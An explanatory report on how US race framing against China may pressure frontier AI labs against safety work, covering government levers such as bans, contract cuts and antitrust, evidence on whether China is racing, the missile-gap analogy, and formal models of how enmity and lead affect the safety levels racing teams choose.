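# Race pressure against AI safety work in US competition with China, including antitrust threats to AI labs

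## How competition with China could turn a government against AI safety work

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and American officials commonly describe the two countries as being in a race. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that losing the American edge would threaten national security (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). This race framing presents AI development as a contest that one side wins and the other loses. Safety work often takes time, and critics of the framing worry that officials who believe in the race may come to see any delay as helping China. The government might then discourage safety measures or punish companies that adopt them, and advanced AI would arrive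 sooner and with fewer precautions.

Only a few companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable AI models. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, counted "at least five" in March 2026 and called it a blessing that their models keep leapfrogging one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). With so few firms, an agreement to slow down is at least conceivable, and a government can easily single one out.

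### What safety work costs

Safety work means the research, testing, safeguards, limits on use and delays that a lab uses to try to prevent serious harm from AI, such as a large cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI system. There are four kinds, and a lab gives up much more for some than for others.

Research and testing tend to burden a lab less than other safety measures. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. This takes staff time and requires Anthropic to give up some secrecy, but the company need not halt a training run.

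Product safeguards are restrictions added to a finished model, such as a filter that stops it from helping a hacker. They take engineering work and turn away some paying users, but a weak safeguard can hurt a company more than a strong one. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

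AI labs can lose customers when they limit who may use their models and for what. When Anthropic refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, the Defense Department cut its use of Claude, the company's AI model. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The refusal may have won Anthropic some consumers, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days.

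Delay could set a lab back the most. It can mean holding back one release for a week or improving models more slowly for years. Amodei was referring to the longer kind when he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. For comparison, Commerce Department analysts placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, published in May 2026. A lab that stopped improving its models for a year on its own would also risk falling behind American rivals.

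Some kinds of safety work would slow US AI development much more than others, so an official can favour one kind and fight another without contradicting himself. A claim that the government opposes "safety" therefore needs to specify which kind. Trump rejected a slowdown in mid-September 2026, but on September 29 he hosted the signing of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact under which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Similarly, the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan calls for removing regulations but gives priority to evaluations and to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policy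 documents.

### Who can press a lab

Six parts of government matter most. The White House can direct the executive branch by order, as in January 2025, when Trump revoked the Biden administration's directive on AI oversight. The Defense Department can stop buying a lab's AI models or name the lab a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to military systems. The Justice Department can sue or prosecute under antitrust law, which restricts monopolies and agreements between competitors, and can tell companies beforehand, in a business review letter, whether it means to challenge their plans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings civil cases over unfair competition and can give advance guidance in an advisory opinion. Congress can write safety rules, override state law or exempt an agreement from antitrust law. Some senators tried to add such an exemption to the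 defense bill, as Gold reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The states can impose safety duties where Congress has not. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three such laws called recent hacking by AI agents a "warning shot".

Nearly all of these powers could be used either for or against safety work. The power that lets the White House ban a model for weak safeguards would also let it hinder a lab with strict ones. Government bodies also put pressure on each other. The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. The labs have asked for a single federal standard, but OpenAI and Anthropic also backed an Illinois bill in May 2026 that requires safety reports from AI developers.

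### The argument, premise by premise

Those who fear that race framing will damage safety rely on a chain of claims, which they seldom write out in full:

1. US officials believe that they are in a race with China which one side will win.
2. Racing lowers the level of safety that a competitor will choose.
3. Officials therefore act against safety measures, especially those that cost time.
4. The labs could escape the race by slowing down together, but antitrust law blocks this joint way out.
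5. As a result, developers build advanced AI faster and less carefully than they otherwise would.

People who agree on little else support the second premise. Amodei wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" makes the dangers of AI more acute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with that sentence but attacked most of the conclusions Amodei drew from it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one is needed, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Early in 2026, Anthropic narrowed its promise to hold back dangerous models, and it now promises to delay only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

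Most of this testimony, though, concerns commercial rivalry between labs, much of it between American firms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has warned of pressure to outpace both rival nations and rival companies, but these pressures are separate. A lab could cut corners to beat a domestic competitor even if China had no AI industry. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the race because, by his account, they spent years stalling regulation. If Tegmark is right, the first premise gives the argument less support than it needs.

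The word "therefore" in the third premise means that the premise holds only if officials have acted against safety measures because of the race. They might have had other reasons, such as a general dislike of regulation, hopes for economic growth or a quarrel with one company. Officials also disagree with each other. In May 2026 Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described a split in Trump's circle, with the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wanting little or no regulation and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanting stricter rules.

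The fourth premise differs somewhat from the others because antitrust law would constrain the labs even without competition from China. In its strong version, the law forbids the agreement that the labs would need. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) says the law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. In the weak version, doubt about the law is enough to keep cautious companies from cooperating. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, including joint safety testing. Such doubt can also hurt the American side of the race. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which proposes clearer rules, says US labs are not working together to stop Chinese developers from copying their models' abilities.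 Race framing matters when labs ask for legal relief, because an official then has to decide whether the country can accept a slower American industry.

Even the conclusion has two parts, speed and care, and one can change without the other. When a government pushes a military contract from a strict lab to a more permissive one, it makes AI use less careful, perhaps without speeding up the development of any new capability.

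### The same events, read the other way

Opponents of a slowdown point out that a lab can stop if it finds its own model too dangerous, because the law does not force it to build anything. When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, with support from several rival executives, Sacks answered that he would back any company's decision to be responsible, but told the labs to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Sacks also thinks the labs' motives are not purely altruistic, because a company faces enormous liability if its product enables a seriously damaging cyberattack.

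Some critics suspect that AI labs want everyone to slow down at once because a joint limit would protect each lab from the others, and costly rules would protect all of them from newcomers. Economists call the second effect regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules so that they burden their rivals. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A month later, the administration likened the exemption request to digging a moat, the business term for whatever keeps competitors away from a profitable market, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. People outside the administration have also been suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the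 AI Frontier*, a piece for the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, called the request a ruse, and Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing that race down.

On this reading, officials who turn the labs down are protecting the country from a rival as well as consumers from a cartel. An agreement between American companies does not bind Chinese ones, so a slowdown might only shrink the American lead. Some officials also regard the lead itself as a form of safety. Trump has said that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington could arrange an AI safety protocol with Beijing only because the United States was ahead.

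The two halves do not depend on each other, and many people accept only one. Karpf distrusts the labs but wants outside regulation, not a faster race. Amodei accepts much of the security half. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also answered the charge of self-interest by writing that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. That is a chief executive's account of his own company, but knowing a lab's motive would settle less than either side supposes, since a rule can both enrich a lab and prevent a disaster. Advising a lab to slow down alone works only if competitors do not take its business, and at the Pentagon one was ready to do so within hours.

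### Degrees of pressure

Pressure on a lab can range from a mocking remark to a ban, and can be divided into five levels by how much government power each one uses.

1. Criticism: officials disparage a safety measure or the people behind it, and nothing else changes. Sacks did this when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, a charge that Kahn examined in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (2026).
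2. Withdrawal of support: the government takes away money, business or backing that it was free to give. The Defense Department was on this rung when it cut its use of Claude. The Action Plan's proposal to revise federal funding according to a state's AI climate applies the same lever to legislatures.
3. Refusal of protection: officials decline to give a legal assurance that the labs have asked for. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).
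4. Threat: an official announces a harm that will follow if the lab goes ahead. A warning that the Justice Department would sue every member of a slowdown agreement would belong here.
5. Penalty: the government carries out the harm, through a lawsuit, a ban or a designation such as the supply chain risk label.

A milder government action can have as much effect as a harsher one. Writers at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argue that the perception that enforcers might act can be enough to deter risk-averse companies from cooperating. A lab can fight a penalty in court, but an agreement it drops on its lawyers' advice leaves no public record.

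The third rung is the hardest to judge, because a refusal leaves the law unchanged. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, for reasons that concerned competition law and the failings of Congress, not China. One cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Many of the same experts still wanted the agencies to issue guidance. A lab without any assurance faces a real risk from private plaintiffs as well as the government. In September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down.

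The White House's ban on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 was a harsh act against a frontier lab, but it does not belong on a scale of pressure against safety work, because the White House imposed it for the opposite reason: it thought the safeguards were too weak.

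## Whether the United States and China are racing, and toward what

Whether pressure on the labs makes sense for the United States depends partly on whether the country is in a race with China, and on what the winner would gain. If the first country to build a particular AI system gains lasting power over the others, a delay of a few months could seriously harm the United States. The harm would be much smaller if the two countries are competing to sell more software.

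### What makes a competition a race

In a race, at least two parties try to reach the same finish, and the first to arrive wins a prize the others cannot have. The contest to land people on the Moon fit this description. The administration compares AI to the space race in its AI Action Plan, but Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that AI has no equivalent of planting a flag on the Moon.

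Other kinds of rivalry lack at least one of these features. Commercial competition has no end, and a company in second place can still make good money. A contest to spread technology, in which each country tries to get its chips, software and standards widely used, also has no end, and a country can win back lost customers.

An arms race does not need a finish line. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined one as rival nations of roughly comparable strength raising their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he treated growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as normal and required more than 10 per cent for an arms race.

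Officials who talk about winning AI may have any of three finishes in mind.

| Possible finish | Are both countries trying to reach it? | Is it the same finish for both? | Does the first to arrive win a lasting prize? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Companies in both are; the Chinese state shows little sign of it and US officials disagree | Yes | Disputed, but possibly an enormous one |
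| Military advantage | Yes | There is no fixed finish | Probably not, unless it uses the advantage to disarm the other |
| Adoption across the economy | Yes | Only partly | Probably a small one |

### Superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match the most capable people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would go far beyond them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains why some people expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest. They argue that once AI systems can do AI research, the leader will improve faster than its rivals, so even a small lead will keep growing. The leader will then use its systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces, until it can disarm other countries with little loss to itself. If so, a lead of a few months could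 be decisive. Their argument also assumes that the winner can control the systems it has built.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson also expect self-improving AI to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. The R1 episode is weaker evidence than it looks, because people were still doing most of the research in 2024 and the argument for a decisive lead concerns a later stage, when AI does the research.

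Two countries are racing only if both are trying to win, however large the prize. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, is the best-known proponent of the view that China is not trying to win. His earliest work on the question was more cautious. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both race rhetoric and an actual race could lead developers to cut corners on safety, or make conflict more likely. But they accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

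Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Amadori and colleagues quote at length. It describes the US-China race for global dominance as largely a fiction, since "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win". It says the actual race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, also by Ó hÉigeartaigh, contrasts these companies' pursuit of superintelligence with China's long-term development goals.

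American companies did much to spread the idea of a national race, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI".

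The article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. A lobbyist's motive is also little evidence of Beijing's intentions, so Altman could have been right about China even if he was serving his own interests.

Chinese policy documents are better evidence. Transformer points out that the government's main AI strategy, AI Plus, concerns the use of AI across industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature approved in March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That translation comes from *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a forum post, which notes that the subject got less than half a sentence in 140 pages. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called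 the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models that month. The state has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious national attempt at AGI.

Chinese officials publicly reject the idea of a race. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reported that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in June 2026 that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry". *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) reported that Xie Feng, the ambassador to the United States, wanted "a race of catching up with one another" that nobody wins or loses. Such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has reason to discourage the leader from racing. *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) quoted a blunter statement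 from Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". A country could hold that position without wanting dominance for itself, but it would still have to keep up.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Rendall and his coauthors see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, though their claim covers only what China says and does in public. They also doubt that Washington has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened chip export controls and let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

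Not all American officials believe in this finish line either. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) found that the idea of racing to superintelligence was gaining influence in US politics but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. Most politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". By late September 2026, however, Trump had adopted the term "super intelligence". According to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry responded that it "attaches importance" to the change, a statement that did not commit China to anything.

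### The case that China is racing

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council wanted to build a Chinese "first-mover advantage" in AI, a phrase that Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) quoted in *AGI*, a set of conference slides. A first-mover advantage is the kind of prize that turns a competition into a race. The plan's wording is therefore some evidence against the view that superintelligence is an American obsession, although the plan did not tie the advantage to AGI.

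The Five-Year Plan can also be read as more ambitious. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that Beijing promises "extraordinary measures" in the plan to help China become a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields.

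China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and those who deny that there is a race take this to mean that Beijing sees AI as a very useful but ordinary technology. Arcesati disagrees, writing in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that for Beijing AI "is unlike any other general-purpose technology". The forum post explains the short clause on AGI differently, suggesting that the planners probably did not understand what they were writing about. If so, China could change course quickly once they understood.

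Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have voiced similar ambitions. These Chinese companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. State finance makes up some of the difference. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bank of China announcement of 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, for the whole AI and robotics industry, much of which has nothing to do with AGI.

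Chinese labs have also tried to catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to gain some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that involved more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has faced similar accusations, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China.

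Copying on that scale shows that these companies badly want to keep up with the American frontier, but not that they are trying to pass it, since a developer cannot overtake a rival by distillation alone. Copying also lowers the value of being first, because each American advance becomes training material for the companies behind.

The Chinese state has given fewer signs of racing than the companies have. One of the clearer signs is that the authorities warned Chinese AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that these leaders might have to reveal confidential information or be used as bargaining chips. The evidence as a whole shows a race to AGI between companies, a few of them Chinese, and a Chinese government that supports those companies but has not made AGI a national goal. Beijing has so much power over its companies that this could change faster than the cycle of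 Five-Year Plans. A decision to pool the country's best chips in one project would be much stronger evidence that the state was racing than anything officials say.

### Military advantage

Both governments want better military AI. According to Janes, a defence intelligence publisher, the Five-Year Plan prioritises the Chinese military's move toward "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and unmanned and autonomous systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said military AI will be a race in which "speed wins". Gao accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI".

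The rivalry between the United States and China is real, but it has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson point out that new weapons have historically given a country only a temporary advantage before others acquired them. To win for good, a country would have to use that advantage to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think officials who have this in mind should say so openly.

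The competition may still be an arms race, which does not need a finish line. It did not meet Wallace's test in 2020, when an independent estimate put American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. The Pentagon's AI budget request, which covers a narrower set of programmes, later rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31 per cent a year. That growth is well above Wallace's threshold, but the threshold applies to total military spending, and AI was still a small part of it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a single weapon, but that it could include an arms race.

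"Security dilemma" may describe the military side better than "race", since it doesn't require a finish line or a prize. In a security dilemma, one state's steps to protect itself make another less secure. The second state responds, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted to attack.

### Adoption across the economy

China's clearest goal is to get people and companies to use AI. The target of its AI Plus initiative is to integrate AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push* also found that Beijing puts deploying practical applications widely ahead of focusing exclusively on the frontier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing in other areas, such as efficiency and AI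 in physical machines, partly because they have fewer advanced chips.

Some of Trump's advisers define victory similarly. To David Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This helps explain why the administration often talks about beating China but has also wanted to sell it chips.

The two goals only partly overlap. China's 90 per cent target concerns its own economy, and it could meet the target without taking customers from American companies. The countries do compete in third markets, where Chinese companies have gained share with cheap models that anyone can download. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects there, meaning that a product gains little value as more people use it, so an early leader can easily lose its customers. Buyers also care about price and reliability, not just ability.

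A slowdown in training more capable models would do limited damage in a contest over adoption, because companies could keep selling their existing models and finding better uses for them. Rules that restrict exports or raise the price of using products would hurt more. An official who cares mainly about adoption therefore has less reason to fear a delay at the frontier than one who expects superintelligence to decide the outcome.

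### The race between companies and the race between countries

Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled AI races, one between a few companies and the other between two superpowers. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks only the companies are racing to AGI. People on both sides of this disagreement often cite evidence about companies to support claims about countries, or the reverse.

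Competition between American companies is easy to document. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. American labs now change places at the top of the rankings almost every month. The chip controls and the Five-Year Plan, by contrast, concern competition between countries. Distillation and the AGI ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek fall between these two kinds of competition, because they show Chinese companies joining a commercial race that American companies started.

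The labs' leaders have mixed the race between countries with the race between companies. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei both say that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. That is a claim about countries, but each man also runs a company that would like to develop AGI before the other's does. A safety rule that bound every American lab equally would ease the pressure between them but would not bind Chinese labs. Lifting such a rule to beat China would also allow the American labs to race each other.

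### Whether believing in a race can start one

Even a mistaken belief that the two countries are racing could lead them to race. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, which then invests more and so confirms the original fear. Rendall and colleagues likewise think that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

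The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 is a useful test case. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that it was also ahead in long-range missiles. The next month, the Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned that such missiles might leave American bombers almost defenceless by 1959. In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles by 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign.

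The United States was ahead in the missile gap. Its reconnaissance satellites, which first returned film in August 1960, found very few Soviet launch sites. In September 1961, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers, and historians now think only about four were operational.

The United States had meanwhile sped up its own missile programmes. In March 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to accelerate Polaris and Minuteman, weeks after his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters that there was no missile gap. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 Polaris submarines. McNamara said in 1967 that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to make up for its weakness, and around 1970 it passed the United States in the number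 of intercontinental missiles.

A false belief therefore helped enlarge an arms race but did not start it. The Soviet Union was already building missiles, the United States had begun Minuteman before the worst estimates appeared, and historians still argue over how much of the later Soviet build-up was a reaction to the American one. The episode is stronger evidence that race talk can intensify a rivalry than that it can start one.

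The analogy with AI also fails in several ways. Americans in 1958 were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas the present dispute is mostly about what China wants, which satellite photographs cannot show. Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake by boasting about their missiles, while Chinese officials deny that they are trying to win. Capabilities may be easier to check now, since anyone can test the models that Chinese labs release, though not those they keep private. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past, and suggests tracking chip smuggling and data centres' energy use to estimate it more accurately.

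American AI labs also differ from the defence contractors that built Cold War missiles. The contractors built missiles because the Pentagon ordered them, and the Pentagon could have ordered fewer. The labs also compete with each other, whatever Washington believes about China. A new American model can help a Chinese lab train its own, whereas a Minuteman missile in its silo did not help Soviet engineers.

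The signs of a spiral are mixed so far. In the summer of 2025, just after the AI Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. But in September 2026, the two governments held their first AI Dialogue during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States. By Xie's account, they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to talk again in November.

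## Why racing can lower safety: the formal models

Companies competing for customers and countries competing for power could both end up with too little safety because each may want everyone to take care but expect to lose if it takes care alone. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but "each agent believes it is in their interest to defect" (quoted in Felstead). Their argument is verbal, but other researchers have modeled the problem mathematically, which requires them to state what each competitor wants and lets them calculate how much safety it would give up.

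### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that no disaster occurs. At a level of 0.25, for example, the chance of disaster is 75%.

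A disaster is worth 0 to every team, whoever caused it. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, and a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, because it would lose everything in a disaster. But if it spends too long on safety, the follower can overtake it.

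Say the leader chooses safety s. The follower has d less capability, so to overtake it must choose a safety level below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − d, which is also what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays when

s − d > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > d/e.

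The leader stops at d/e, the highest level at which the follower would still rather let it win. Since safety cannot exceed 1,

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and d/e.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model and also show that the follower's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. At these safety levels the follower's score equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more care.

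With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. Overtaking would be worth almost 0.3 to the follower, compared with only 0.1 for letting the leader win.

### Lower hostility or a longer lead

Halving enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety from 0.25 to 0.5, and so does doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4. People can therefore use the same formula to argue for opposed policies, such as talks with Beijing to reduce enmity or tighter chip controls to hold China back.

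Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing discoveries or merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a promise by AI developers to give away part of any enormous profits. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager proposed a trade in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. They found that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, though when the rewards for winning are high, this depends on how far the laggard is behind.

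The two policies can also undermine each other. Suppose the United States has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.4, so safety is 0.5. If it raises its lead to 0.3 through measures that China regards as an attack, and enmity doubles as a result, safety falls to 0.375. Increasing the lead improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity.

The lead in the formula is the gap in capability before either team trades any capability for safety. It makes the AI safer only because the leader uses it up by taking precautions. At an enmity of 1, the leader can take precautions that use up exactly its lead. The model therefore supports officials who call the American lead a form of safety only if they let the labs use it this way. If they discourage every delay to preserve the lead, the country gets none of the safety that the lead could have provided.

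### Where government pressure enters

Race rhetoric would raise e, the enmity between the two teams. If it persuaded them to regard each other's victory as twice as bad, e might rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and with a lead of 0.2 the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Han and several coauthors similarly warn in a paper on incentives that believing in a race may lead people to cut corners whether or not the race is real. But officials mostly talk about China, which need not make OpenAI more hostile to Anthropic and might even make the American labs feel that they are on the same side.

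A ban on agreements would remove the outcome that both teams prefer. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, racing gives the leader a payoff of 0.25 and the follower 0.05. If both could bind themselves to complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be four times higher, at 1 and 0.2. A promise would not be enough, because the follower could break it, choose a safety level just under 0.8 and win. The teams need an enforceable agreement, and if the law forbids one, they are left with the lower payoffs from racing.

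The government could also punish caution directly, for example by cancelling a careful lab's contracts. In the model, if each unit of safety reduced both teams' speed by two units instead of one, the leader's safety would be d/(2e), or 0.125. But an American penalty would not apply to a Chinese follower. If only the leader lost two units, its safety would be d/(1 + e), or about 0.11. Government funding for safety research would raise the leader's safety instead.

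Nobody has measured enmity or the lead on these scales, so the numbers show only the direction of each effect.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when there are more teams and when teams know less about each other. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
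|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams generally make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more to winning than skipping precautions. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

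Surprisingly, a race can be more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Two nearly level teams then know they are close, and each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. When capabilities are secret, a strong team can assume that it is probably ahead, so it has less reason to cut safety. But public knowledge can be safer than secrecy when enmity between the teams is low and capability matters little.

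Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that this result depends on how much luck affects research. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins. Their model gives the weaker team some chance, and they call a race "decisive" when a small advantage nearly guarantees victory. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners greatly improves a team's chance of winning. When luck matters more, both teams take more care, and public information becomes safer than private information. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both teams choose less safety, because each bears the full burden of its own care but shares the benefit with the other.

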